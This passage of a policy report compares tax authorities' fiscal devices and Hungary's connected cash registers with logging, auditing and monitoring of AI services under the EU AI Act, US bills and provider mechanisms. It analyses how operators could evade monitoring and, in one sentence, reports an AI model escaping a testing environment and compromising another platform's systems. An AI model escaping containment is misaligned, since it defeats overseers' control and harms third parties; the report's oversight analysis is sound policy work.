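For *The Customer is King*, Fjeldstad, Kagoma and colleagues posted enumerators outside Tanzanian businesses to check whether each departing customer had a receipt. The enumerators then interviewed both the customers and the business. Unlike mystery shopping, this method captured real purchases by the shop's usual customers, so the shopkeeper could not have treated them differently because they looked like inspectors. It also showed whether a business gave receipts to some customers and not to others.

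A business wants receipts for its supplies because it can deduct the VAT, but a family buying dinner can't deduct anything, so it has no use for a receipt and may pay less without one. CMI, a Norwegian research institute, argues in a 2025 brief that Tanzania's devices had limited impact because consumers had no demand for receipts. The Rwandan shopping exercise supports this, since asking for a receipt tripled the share of visits that produced one.

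Governments have tried to get customers to ask for receipts by offering prizes and tax deductions. Tanzania and Rwanda have both run lotteries for customers who collect receipts. Rwanda offered a few prizes in kind, and Steenbergen describes the initial results as generally disappointing. A scheme in Brazil did much better, with an estimated 22% rise in VAT over four years. South Korea, Portugal and some other countries let people with receipts deduct part of their purchases from their income tax. Casey and Castro point out that this is expensive and gives customers a reason to exaggerate their purchases.

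Customers' receipts also can't replace inspections entirely. People send in whatever receipts they have, many from shops that were already honest. The shops that most need checking don't give receipts, so their customers have nothing to send.

### Kenya: a success that neighbours copied too soon

Kenya was the first country in the region to require fiscal devices, in January 2005. VAT had already been growing as a share of GDP since about 2001. Casey and Castro looked beyond the early rise in VAT revenue that followed the requirement and found that the devices did not produce a sustained increase above that trend. Officials elsewhere often cited the early rise as a reason to require devices too.

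Two other policies probably explain most of the increase after 2005. Kenya required certain buyers to pay the VAT on their purchases directly to the tax authority instead of to the supplier, a system called VAT withholding, which raised collections by almost 1% of GDP. The government also left many of firms' VAT refund claims unpaid, which made its revenue look higher than it was. Collections dropped sharply around 2012.

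Two surveys in Kenyan towns did associate the devices with better compliance. Both relied on business people's accounts of their own experience, and neither had figures from before the mandate, so Casey and Castro reasonably give them little weight. The business associations they consulted were also positive about the devices. Their members tended to be larger firms that already paid their taxes, and they liked the idea that competitors would have to do the same.

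Waseem notes that many businesses found ways to avoid using the machines. The authority had made this easier by rushing the introduction. It had planned to give firms six months to prepare, but the regulations came out late and the start date stayed the same. Only a few suppliers were ready, so prices were high. Firms could deduct the cost from their VAT in the first year, but those that needed several machines still had to raise the money to buy them. Small retailers resisted vigorously, often because nobody had explained what the devices were for.

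Maintenance was worse, since the main supplier of parts offered no service outside Nairobi. In rural areas, the electricity was so unreliable that some businesses had to buy generators. A shopkeeper in a distant town whose machine broke down could stop trading until someone repaired it, or keep selling without it.

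## Hungary: cash registers connected to the tax authority

Since September 2014, most Hungarian shops and restaurants have needed a cash register that reports to the tax authority, NAV, about every half hour. NAV uses the data to decide which shops to visit, whereas officials in Ethiopia and Rwanda made little use of the sales data their devices sent. The Hungarian businesses already had to use cash registers, just not connected ones, so the evidence from Hungary gives a rough idea of what the connection adds.

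### What the connection changes

A sealed memory inside each Hungarian cash register records when the register opens and closes, any power cuts, and the value and tax rate of each item sold. It does not allow deletions. Three independent experts must certify that no hidden software can run on the machine. These features resemble the Swedish and German designs, but the Hungarian register also encrypts its new records and sends them to the tax authority, NAV, over the mobile network.

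Suppose a café enters a lunch at 12:40 and the register sends the record to NAV at 13:00. If the owner manages to delete the lunch from the register's memory at closing time, the register will no longer match NAV's copy. The owner has only 20 minutes to alter the record before NAV receives it, whereas an owner whose register keeps its records in the shop has until the next inspection.

NAV can also see gaps and odd patterns without sending an inspector. For example, a restaurant that records 60 sales on most Fridays might record only 12 on one of them, or its register might be open from noon to three with no sales. If a register stops sending data, its record of closing times and power cuts can later help NAV tell whether the shop was closed or someone had unplugged the register.

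According to the OECD, inspectors carry a device that shows working registers on a map and gives them a shop's data on the spot. They can check that the shop has the registers it has declared, and that the money in the till matches the recorded total. These checks don't reveal a sale if staff never enter it and pocket the cash, so inspectors still need test purchases.

The design depends on a reliable network. Hungary chose mobile operators because they covered almost the whole country and NAV could identify them. Online AI services already have a connection, so this would be one of the easier parts to copy.

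### A late and uneven rollout

The finance ministry presented its draft rules in December 2012 and wanted the registers in place by April 2013. It postponed the deadline several times, finally to 31 August 2014. By then shops had installed over 170,000 registers and could choose from 146 licensed models, according to XpatLoop's *Online Cash Registers Helped Whiten Hungary’s Economy* (2014). A business that kept using an old register risked a fine of up to 1 million forints (about €2,800) and closure for 12 working days.

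The mandate covered most retailers, restaurants and hotels. It exempted market stalls, online and mail-order sellers, and caterers at events. In 2016 the government extended it to other services and to car dealers.

For firms with annual turnover below 500 million forints, the state paid 50,000 forints (about €140) towards each register, for up to five registers. The subsidies cost 6.2 billion forints, enough for 124,000 registers at the full rate.

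Thousands of firms ordered registers at once, and suppliers could deliver them only gradually, so some firms waited half a year. Firms could choose when to order but had little control over when the register came. This let economists compare firms that had a connected register with similar firms still waiting for one.

### Two estimates from the same tax data

*The effect of the introduction of online cash registers on reported turnover* (Lovics, Szőke and colleagues, 2019), a paper for Hungary's central bank, covers 16,050 firms that installed their first connected register between late 2013 and the August 2014 deadline. The same four researchers revised the work in *Digitalization against the shadow economy* (Ván, Lovics and colleagues, 2022), which covers 20,634 firms. One of the four worked at the finance ministry, which had drafted the rules, but their results are much less favorable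 than the official ones.

Both papers use a fixed-effects model, which compares each firm with its own past and removes changes common to similar firms in the same quarter. The Quebec study similarly subtracted the change outside the province. The researchers ran the model separately for retail and hospitality and for firms of different sizes, measured by turnover before the mandate.

| Firms by turnover | Retail, 2019 | Retail, 2022 | Hospitality, 2019 | Hospitality, 2022 |
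|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 23.0% | 10.4% | 35.1% | 13.4% |
| Second fifth | 5.4% | 2.4% | 13.2% | 4.0% |
| Third fifth | 0.9% for the top three fifths together | 1.8% | 6.7% for the top three fifths together | 7.7% |
| Fourth fifth | | 1.3% | | 4.2% |
| Largest fifth | | −0.8% | | 5.1% |

None of the estimates for the top three fifths of retailers by turnover is distinguishable from zero. Most of these firms are not large. In the 2019 study, the lowest of the three fifths starts at an annual turnover of 15.1 million forints, or about €43,000.

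The estimates for the smallest firms fell by more than half between the two papers, probably because the sample changed. The 2019 study included only firms with usable corporate tax returns, which many small firms lacked. When Ván and colleagues limited their sample to firms that pay corporate tax, the estimated effect on the smallest retailers rose again. The 2022 figures are the better guide to small businesses as a whole. Tóth, Ván and colleagues reached the same conclusions about firm size in the journal version of the study, *Digitalization against tax evasion* (2025).

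Ván and colleagues also tested the method with false installation dates, such as one year before the real date. They tried three false dates on each of the ten groups of firms, and only two of the 30 tests showed an effect distinguishable from zero, about as many as expected by chance. However, a version of the model that accounted for each firm's turnover in the previous quarter gave noticeably smaller effects for some groups.

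In firms that installed registers at different times, the first installation seems to have mattered most. When Ván and colleagues counted from the last installation instead of the first, the estimate for the smallest firms was much lower. They suggest that owners changed their behaviour once any of their registers was sending data to NAV.

### Whether the rise lasted

The 2022 paper's event study estimates the effect separately for each quarter before and after installation. Firms did not clearly differ before installation. Afterwards, reported turnover in hospitality rose by about 10% at first and later by about 15%, although the difference between those figures could be chance. In retail it rose by about 5%, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero in most quarters.

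The rise in turnover looks more durable than Sweden's, which disappeared within months. But by the end of August 2014 every firm in the sample had a connected register, so there were no unconnected firms left for comparison. The estimates for later years therefore rely on the model's assumptions about how turnover would have developed without the registers. The evidence for an immediate rise is good, but the evidence that it lasted is weaker.

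### Why small firms and restaurants responded more

Before the mandate, NAV had concentrated its inspections on large companies. Small shops had less reason to fear an inspection and probably hid a larger share of their sales, so automatic reporting affected them more. Large retailers also have many employees who would notice false books, as Quebec's restaurant chains do.

Ván and colleagues attribute part of the difference between sectors to what businesses spend money on. A shop spends most of its money on goods, while a restaurant or hotel spends more on staff. A shop that hides sales may also have to hide the purchases behind them, which may appear in other firms' records. A restaurant can pay staff in cash from its hidden sales, as in Quebec. The OECD reports that the number of registered employees rose after the mandate, which fits this explanation, but employment was also recovering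 from a long economic crisis.

### The official 15%

The OECD reports that VAT revenue in the affected sectors rose by 15% in the first year, and elsewhere in the same report attributes the increase to the registers. Ván and colleagues estimate that the registers increased retailers' own VAT payments by only 0.1% and those of hospitality firms by 2.6%.

The 15% appears to include the effects of everything else that happened in 2014. Household consumption was growing again after years of decline, and real turnover rose by about 5% in retail and 5% to 8% in hospitality. The government had also started requiring firms to send NAV itemised summaries of their domestic VAT invoices and had limited large cash payments between businesses. In 2015 it began tracking goods transported by road. Lovics and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no other significant legal change occurred between 2013 and 2015,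 but the 2022 paper lists these measures.

Timing is another problem for the official figure. About a third of the firms in the 2019 study did not get their first connected register until the third quarter of 2014. The registers could hardly have added 15% to the whole year's revenue when so many firms went half the year without one.

### How much tax the registers brought in

A 10% rise among small shops adds little to national revenue, because the largest 1% of retailers pay 76% of the sector's VAT. Ván and colleagues estimate that the registers raised VAT revenue by 6 billion forints a year, or 0.2% of the national total. They attribute about 7% of the fall in Hungary's missing VAT between 2012 and 2015 to the registers.

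The 6 billion includes tax from suppliers. Firms that reported more sales also reported more purchases, and they could deduct the VAT on those purchases. Suppose a grocer reports another 100,000 forints in sales and 90,000 in purchases, both before VAT at Hungary's 27% rate. The grocer owes 27,000 forints on the sales but deducts 24,300 for the purchases, so it pays only 2,700 more. If the wholesaler had also been hiding its sales to the grocer and now declares them, the state gets the other 24,300 from the wholesaler.

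The study's total depends on this happening. But if the wholesaler had declared the sale all along, the state gains only the grocer's 2,700. Retail and hospitality firms themselves paid only about 1.4 billion forints more a year, so the true gain could be well below 6 billion.

It could also be higher. Ván and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because some firms may have become more honest when the government announced the registers, before they installed one. Their model cannot detect a change that affects all firms at once. They cite separate Hungarian research in which the threat of an audit had a much larger effect on reported income than actual audits would suggest.

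The largest retailers are the other major uncertainty. If they had responded as strongly as the largest hospitality firms, the annual gain would have been 49.1 billion forints. Even a 1% response, which the data can't rule out, would more than double the estimated total. Economists can measure the effect on thousands of small shops quite precisely without knowing what happened at the few companies that pay most of the tax. An AI regulator would have this problem from the start, because there are only a handful of providers to compare.

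If the extra revenue was 6 billion forints a year, it would cover the subsidies in about a year. If it was 1.4 billion, that would take between four and five years. Ván and colleagues conclude that the state gained more than it spent. They had no figures for the cost of NAV's computer systems, which they assume were fairly cheap, and they left out anything firms paid beyond the subsidy.

### Electronic receipts since 2025

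Hungary is now replacing these registers. In its draft of the new rules, the economy ministry says the old system gave the authorities unprecedented detail about sales but is due for an upgrade after a decade (Nemzetgazdasági Minisztérium, 2025). The new e-cash registers issue digital receipts and send the data automatically. The rules took effect in April 2025, and firms could start using licensed devices that July (NAV, 2025).

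Some e-cash registers are physical devices, and others run in the cloud. NAV licensed the first physical one only on 7 August 2026, according to Store Insider's *Forgalomba kerülhet az első hardveralapú e-pénztárgép* (2026). Firms that must have a connected register can keep their old one until 1 July 2028. After that, they will generally need a physical e-cash register, according to Fiscal Requirements, a trade site. Quebec, by contrast, has replaced its sealed boxes with online software.

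Since 1 September 2026, the government has also required businesses that write receipts by hand or print them from a computer to send the receipt data to NAV. The change lets NAV monitor about 270,000 more businesses, according to the headline of Szabó (2026), *270 ezren kerülnek a NAV látóterébe, akik erre nem figyelnek, komoly bajba kerülhetnek*. They include hairdressers, electricians and market traders, whom Ancsy (2026), in *NAV*, describes as mostly new to regular online reporting.

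NAV promised not to issue fines under the new duty before January 2027 (Népszava, *Kedden indul a kötelező nyugtaadat-szolgáltatás, de januárig nem bírságol a NAV*, 2026). In the first three months, it received data on paper receipts from over 80,000 businesses, and firms started using 19,000 e-cash registers (Ancsy, *Már több mint 80 ezer vállalkozás papírnyugtáira lát rá a NAV*, 2026). If the figure of 270,000 newly covered businesses is right, well over half had not yet sent any data, though some may not have issued any receipts.

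A hairdresser who types receipts into NAV's website is self-reporting, with no module involved. The law currently allows three days to send the data and will allow seven from January. The longer deadline is easier for small businesses, but it gives the owner a week to decide which receipts to report, whereas a connected register transmits every half hour. NAV's free e-cash register app, which runs on an ordinary phone, avoids the delay by sending each receipt's data automatically.

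### A database of everyone's sales

Central collection also creates a new target for thieves. When shops keep their own records, a thief has to break into each one separately. NAV's database contains the sales of most of the country's retailers, including details useful to competitors, such as what each shop sells, when and at what price.

Hungary used bank-level encryption for the old registers' connections, but this does not protect data from someone with access to the database. For the new registers, the economy ministry has proposed that registered auditors check the security of cloud-based systems and that the maker of the tax control unit certify physical devices, according to Fiscal Requirements. Both checks apply to the registers and would not protect the data once NAV has it.

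The data also have other uses. *What can we learn about payment choice from seeing all retail transactions?* (Ilyés and Varga, 2017) uses anonymised receipts from 2015 and 2016 to study which shops accept cards. According to R-bloggers' *Online cash register data in the measurement of retail trade turnover*, Hungary's statistical office uses register data to measure retail sales, so firms have fewer forms to fill in. Firms can also load their own records from NAV into their accounting software. These uses are sensible, but each gives more people or programs access to the data.

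Removing names offers limited protection in a concentrated market. One company made 21% of sales by the larger retailers in the 2019 study, so anyone who saw the turnover figures could probably guess which it was. AI providers would be at least as easy to recognise. Their logs could also contain what customers wrote, which is usually more sensitive than a restaurant bill. A regulator could collect only counts, times and fingerprints and leave the text with the provider, but the provider would then have to keep the text, and inspectors would have to request it whenever they needed it.

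## AI services today: the EU logging duty and what providers already record

The closest counterpart to a cash-register mandate in enacted AI law is the logging duty in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. High-risk AI systems must record events automatically, and firms must keep the logs for at least six months. But the firm designs, protects and stores its own log, much like a shop whose cash register has no certified part. In the United States, the leading bills of late 2026 would rely on evaluators and auditors instead of devices. AI providers already record a good deal for their own purposes, mostly to protect themselves from their customers.

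### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events throughout its life. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German electrical engineering association, lists the log's purposes: helping to detect risks and major changes to the system, letting the developer monitor the system after selling it, and letting the business that uses it watch how it operates.

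The Act lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who verified the result. Developers of other systems have to work out which events are relevant. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants might log every score, while a competitor logs only errors and software updates, and each could argue that it had complied.

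Article 19 requires the developer to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, though other laws, especially on data protection, can set a different period. Article 26 puts the same duty on the business user. The developer therefore has to keep the log if the ranking software runs on its servers, and the employer has to keep it if the software runs in-house. The software may also send each job application to a large AI provider's model. Neither duty covers the provider's own record of that request, unless the provider is also the developer or business user of the ranking system.

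The authorities do not receive logs automatically, but under Article 21 the developer must give them access on a reasoned request. The authorities also have the general powers of EU product inspectors, including unannounced visits and buying products under a false identity, and the Act lets them use these powers remotely. An inspector could therefore submit a fictitious job application and later ask to see the record of it. Quebec's inspectors used the same kind of check to catch restaurants that had left out sales.

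The maximum fine for breaching the developer's duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is a far stronger deterrent than the Swedish fee of 12,500 kronor, if an authority can discover the breach.

### Where the duty stops short of a fiscal mandate

The AI Act does not require a certified logging component, tamper-proof storage or automatic transmission of logs. For most high-risk uses, the developer assesses its own compliance. The Act does require protection against cyberattacks, but it describes these as attempts by unauthorised third parties, which excludes the developer's own authorised engineers.

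Suppose a bank's credit-scoring system logs 1,000 decisions and an engineer deletes ten of them. The deletion may well break the duty to keep the logs, but the Act does not require the counters, signatures or hash chain that would reveal it. A German cash-register signing module numbers each transaction, so deleting records would leave gaps in the sequence.

| Feature | Fiscal mandates | EU AI Act |
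|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Most firms in the listed trades, or every electronic register | High-risk uses only |
| Content of the record | Set by law: each sale, its amount and its tax | Chosen mainly by the developer |
| Certified component | Signing module, control unit or whole register | None |
| Protection against the operator | Signatures, counters or seals | None required |
| Delivery to the authority | Every half hour in Hungary, on inspection in Germany | On a reasoned request |
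| Copy outside the firm | Customer's receipt, and sometimes the authority's database | None required |

The difference in coverage may matter most. The high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and border control, as well as AI in some regulated products. A general chatbot or programming agent is not high-risk just because it is powerful. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Ansari points out that such thresholds do not cover what happens when a finished model answers requests. The largest AI services can therefore operate without any duty under the Act to log individual requests.

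### Uncertain dates and unfinished standards

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of the high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Firms may therefore have to start logging later than the original text says.

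Two standards, both still drafts when VDE described them in December 2025, would fill in the details. EN 18229-1, a European standard, covers logging and other aspects of trustworthiness. The EU intends to give it official status, so that firms following it could presume they meet the corresponding parts of the Act. EN 18229-1 refers to ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard devoted to logging.

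The international draft specifies much more of what to record than Article 12 does. It covers routine operation, automated checks and human interventions, with details such as error codes, failed operations, recovery steps and times. Following it would make logs much more useful for finding out why a system failed.

The draft standard is less useful against a dishonest operator, because each firm's own governance rules determine who can read, write or delete its logs. The logging component can be software, hardware or both, and the draft sets no fixed format, although an annex offers a sample. This flexibility is sensible for an engineering standard that has to suit both medical devices and hiring software. But a regulator could receive logs in a different format from each firm, much as the Rwandan authority received inconsistent product names from shopkeepers.

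### American bills that rely on people

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a review in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, ranks it as the strongest of three major federal bills. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

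Three members of the House of Representatives, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of the bill on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. They also promise incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and would let states adopt stronger rules (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

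The other two bills, like the first, are not law. Both would use independent organisations to verify what companies do. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Its original version, from July, required large developers to have independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

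Evaluators have advantages over a module. They can ask an engineer why a test result changed or notice a danger that no technical standard lists, while a module records only what its designers anticipated. The Rwandan shopping exercise also suggests that a permanent official presence would affect behaviour, since shopkeepers nearly always issued receipts when an official sat with them.

However, an evaluator who tests a model in March can't observe the millions of requests it answers in April. The operator might change the model, its instructions or its filters in the meantime. To find out whether that happened, the evaluator would need records, and would have to either trust the company's own or introduce a protected way of keeping them.

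One part of the SAFE AI Act could create a need for such records. It would allow CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, to make companies set and respect limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to developing new models. If a company agreed to a limit on computing power, evaluators would need a reliable count of what it used, and a certified counter would suit that task better than manual record-keeping.

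The bill's timetable is its main weakness, as Hashim and colleagues argue. The emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it in June 2027, they would start in December 2028.

The White House is moving faster on auditors. Its SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. California, New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). A new California bill, the Assure Act, would go further and place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026).

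All of this depends on having enough competent auditors. Lawmakers are still learning what AI evaluators do and where their work can go wrong, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Tax authorities bought the devices first and then often lacked the staff to use the data.

### Rules that come closer to a built-in component

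Two other American proposals concern a "kill switch", which would presumably have to be part of the AI system or the service around it. Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped a testing environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the policy podcast The Framework (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Senator Kennedy planned his own kill switch bill for September, but that Congress had no timetable for a vote on it.

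A switch could stop a service without recording what the service had done. Providers can already throttle, suspend or cut off a customer, so a law would add most by giving someone outside the company the power to use the switch, or by requiring proof that the switch worked.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires services that generate text, images, audio or video to mark their output as artificial in a form that machines can detect. Unlike the logging duty, this requirement covers general AI services, and it applies to each output. The customer receives the mark with the output, much as a customer in Austria receives a signature on the receipt. But no authority certifies the marking component, and an inspector can learn from the mark only that a machine made the output, not who requested it or whether the provider logged the request.

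Self-driving cars provide the best existing model. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that can keep their lane and distance without the driver's continuous control. Each car must have a recorder that logs when the automated system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. The regulation requires protection against data tampering, and an approval authority must approve the type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it.

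This is a certified recorder inside an automated system, though not an online AI service. It is practicable largely because it only has to record whether the car or the driver was in control. A log of "relevant events" in a hiring system would be much harder to certify, because someone would first have to decide what the log should contain.

### Twenty mechanisms at four vendors

A regulator that wanted more than the AI Act requires could build on much that AI providers already do. Ansari's review of twenty mechanisms draws mainly on documentation that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published by 22 May 2026, and it covers Amazon's Bedrock in less detail. Ansari left out Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service because it largely repackages OpenAI's product.

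Each mechanism gets one of four readiness ratings. A mechanism is "currently deployable" if at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. "Near-term" mechanisms need two or three more years of integration, and those rated as requiring research need five to ten years. "Speculative" mechanisms exist only as academic ideas.

| Type | Currently deployable | Not yet deployable |
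|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Token counts; separate counts of reasoning and cached tokens; region that served the request; account identity and request tracing | Classifying requests by which parts of a model they activate (near-term); energy and cost per request (speculative) |
| Verification | Signed tool calls and reasoning; reports of capability tests; records of retrieved sources; visible reasoning | Attestation from a trusted execution environment (near-term); mathematical proof of which model produced an output (research); hardware-backed certificate for each output (research) |
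| Enforcement | Access control; output filters; geographic limits; rate limits; rules on what an AI agent may do; isolated environments for its tools; off-switch | None |

Fifteen of the twenty are in the most ready class, but the rating describes the available technology, not whether a regulator could rely on it. For example, records of retrieved sources count as deployable even though the model writes the citations itself and nothing makes them tamper-evident. Companies report the results of their own capability tests, and no vendor signs those results cryptographically. Visible reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

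Some of the evidence is also short-lived or inconsistent. The rating for capability tests is based partly on an OpenAI platform that the company had scheduled to close on 30 November 2026. Ansari credits three vendors with such reporting in one passage and all four in another. Neither problem changes the overall conclusion much, because token counts, account records and filters are clearly in wide use.

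A second person independently rated seven randomly chosen mechanisms and agreed exactly with Ansari on five. The second rater was one step more cautious on the other two, signed tool calls and visible reasoning. Ansari reports a weighted kappa of 0.74, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The weighting penalises small disagreements less than large ones.

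The simpler version treats every disagreement alike and gives 0.53. The raters agreed on 71% of the mechanisms, compared with about 39% expected by chance, so agreement beyond chance was 32 percentage points out of a possible 61. With only seven mechanisms, one more disagreement would have lowered the figure noticeably, as Ansari acknowledges. The check covered only the readiness ratings, not Ansari's separate ratings of how well each mechanism resists dishonest parties, which matter more for a mandate.

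### Dishonest users and dishonest operators

A dishonest user is a customer who tries to get forbidden answers or exceed a limit, perhaps by spreading requests over 50 accounts. The provider usually wants to stop this abuse, which can cost it money or damage its reputation. A dishonest operator is a firm that runs the service and might under-report requests, disable a filter or substitute another model, while controlling the equipment that would detect this.

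Ansari rated the mechanisms against both, at three levels of capability, the highest being that of a state. The table shows how many of the twenty mechanisms are adequate in each case.

| Capability | Adequate against a dishonest user | Adequate against a dishonest operator |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High | 3 | 0 |

The pattern is unsurprising because AI providers built these controls to protect their own services. Shop owners likewise first bought cash registers to stop staff from stealing the takings, and tax authorities only later used them to check on the owners.

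Ansari rates 17 mechanisms inadequate against a state-level operator and three partial: attestation, signed tool calls and rate limits. Such an operator can run the model on its own computers, away from the platform's counters and filters. The partial rating for rate limits looks generous. Ansari argues that the operator still needs the platform to reach commercial scale, but one with enough computers of its own would not.

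Hostile states would ignore a domestic mandate, and they are not its main target. The medium level is the more useful guide to what a large company could do, because such a company employs capable engineers but remains within reach of the courts. At that level, only attestation and signed tool calls are adequate. Ansari rated attestation as if providers already offered it with their AI models, but none of the four providers did.

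Signed tool calls are already on sale, but the AI provider holds the signing key. Anthropic, for instance, signs its model's reasoning so that its servers can recognise the text if a customer sends it back. This protects Anthropic from customers who alter the text, but it would not help a regulator detect changes made by Anthropic itself. A regulator currently has almost nothing on this list to rely on if a provider falsifies its own records.

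These ratings cover products that firms run voluntarily, without a regulator's seal, inspections or penalties. They show that requiring providers to keep their existing controls would not be enough, but they can't show how well a purpose-built module would work.

### What a signed receipt for each request would cost

A provider can strengthen its log by giving customers evidence from it. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that checks each AI request against a policy and issues a signed receipt for the decision. The receipt includes the log record's number and fingerprint. A customer who keeps it can later challenge the operator to produce the matching record, just as Quebec's inspectors looked in a restaurant's module for the bills they had scanned.

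The receipt also shows whether the record was in permanent storage before the decision went out. A system that sends the decision before saving the record can lose the record in a crash. An operator could also use crashes as an excuse for missing entries.

Waiting for permanent storage is much slower. On a single Apple computer, the prototype handled about 27,000 requests a second without waiting and about 240 when it waited for each record. The median delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. Nobody would notice that delay in a service that takes seconds to answer, so the lower volume is the more serious problem. Adding parallel workers did not help, because the records had to go into a single sequence. At that rate, a service with 100,000 requests a second would need over 400 separate logs, and an inspector would have to check that none was missing. A commercial system would probably be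 faster, since Beshane tested a research prototype on one machine.

Beshane acknowledges that the prototype does not protect against an operator who replaces the software, keys and logs together, or who sends requests around the logger. Fiscal devices try to address the same weaknesses with sealed keys and test purchases.

### How long providers keep records

Providers' retention periods are mostly shorter than the AI Act's six months. By default, OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse for 30 days, according to the vendor documents that Ansari reviewed. Google keeps its abuse-monitoring records for 90 days, or 60 days under special terms for certain powerful models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. Oddly, the models with the greatest potential for misuse have the shorter period.

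An investigator who asked on 1 June about a request made on 1 March, 92 days earlier, would be too late under any of these terms. Under a six-month rule, the record would still exist. The shorter periods do not in themselves breach the AI Act, because its duty covers the logs of high-risk systems, not every request to a general model.

With OpenAI's approval, customers can reduce the records further by having their content left out of the abuse logs or choosing "zero data retention". A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want this, but it means a regulator can't assume the provider has the text of a request, even the next day.

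The published terms on access to logs are written mainly for customers. OpenAI lets an organisation's administrators retrieve the audit logs of their own account. Google always records administrative changes, but customers have to switch on the logs that show who accessed data. If a customer uses another company's model through Google and wants full records of requests and responses, Google writes them to a database that the customer owns. This logging works only over a regional connection, not the global one.

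Ansari defines request tracing to include giving regulators or auditors access under documented procedures. The evidence for its top readiness rating consists mostly of customer accounts, customers' logs and security certificates. A mandate could use the same records, but it would have to give regulators a right of access and make someone responsible for keeping a complete copy.

### The privacy objection

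People ask AI services about illnesses, debts and legal trouble. Ansari considers monitoring individual requests closer to surveilling communications than to financial reporting, and notes that it is unresolved whether privacy laws such as the EU's would allow monitoring detailed enough for effective enforcement. The public may also resist such monitoring more than rules on training, which directly affect only a few companies.

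This objection is strong against storing the text of requests but weaker against a limited log of times, counts, filter verdicts and fingerprints. Beshane's prototype keeps roughly such a log, storing fingerprints and selected details instead of the prompt.

Even fingerprints can reveal information. If a field can contain only "approved" or "refused", anyone can compute the fingerprints of both words and see which one matches. Adding a secret random value to each entry before computing the fingerprint prevents this, but somebody has to keep those values safe. The details around a request can also be sensitive, such as a record that an account used a mental-health service at 3 a.m. every day, even if the record includes none of the conversation.

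A limited log could show an inspector that the filter approved a request, but not whether the approval was correct. The inspector would need the text to judge that, and the provider wouldn't have kept it for a customer with zero data retention. A regulator would have to restrict zero data retention or accept that it couldn't review some of the filter's decisions. It seems reasonable to start with limited records and allow access to text only in specific investigations, because a regulator can extend a log later but can't undo a leak of private conversations.

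Several countries may also have a claim on the same log. A person in Kenya might send a request to an American company, which processes it in an Irish data centre. Ansari argues that many countries have little influence over how companies train models and can mainly regulate how people use them. These countries therefore have the most reason to want access to providers' logs, though the logs may be under another country's jurisdiction.

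### Models on private machines

A mandate on providers doesn't cover a model that someone runs on their own computer. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so more capable models will run on private machines over time. Ansari estimates that the training computation needed for a given level of ability falls by roughly a factor of three a year.

Networks that spread a single request over many people's computers at least have an identity that an authority could try to monitor, unlike a computer that runs a model offline. Ansari sees rules on the chips themselves as the fallback for offline use.

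A mandate on AI providers could encourage customers to run models privately, much as Germany's rule on signing modules gave shops a reason to keep an open cash drawer. A company that objected to the log could move its work to a downloaded model. Many customers would stay because switching is inconvenient or because they need the most capable models. But those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to leave, and the provider's log would show only that they had stopped sending requests.

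## Usage metering: checking the token counts that AI providers report

AI providers charge by the token, so token counts are the records they have the most reason to keep carefully. But a customer checking the count can see only some of the billed tokens, and with reasoning models usually less than half.

### What a bill counts

Input tokens are the prompt and any documents the customer sends with it. Output tokens are what the model writes. A reasoning model also writes out its working before it answers, and OpenAI and Google bill this hidden working as output.

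*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the record of one request to OpenAI's o4-mini to solve a maths problem about a ship's speed.

| Part of the request | Tokens | Can the customer see the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 130 | Yes |
| Answer | 326 | Yes |
| Reasoning | 2,624 | No |
| Total | 3,080 | |

Reasoning made up 88.9% of the output and 85.2% of all tokens. Its share of the bill lies between those two figures, as long as an input token costs no more than an output token. If an output token costs four times as much as an input token, for example, the request costs the same as 11,930 input tokens (130 + 4 × 2,950). Reasoning accounts for 10,496 of those, or 88.0% of the bill.

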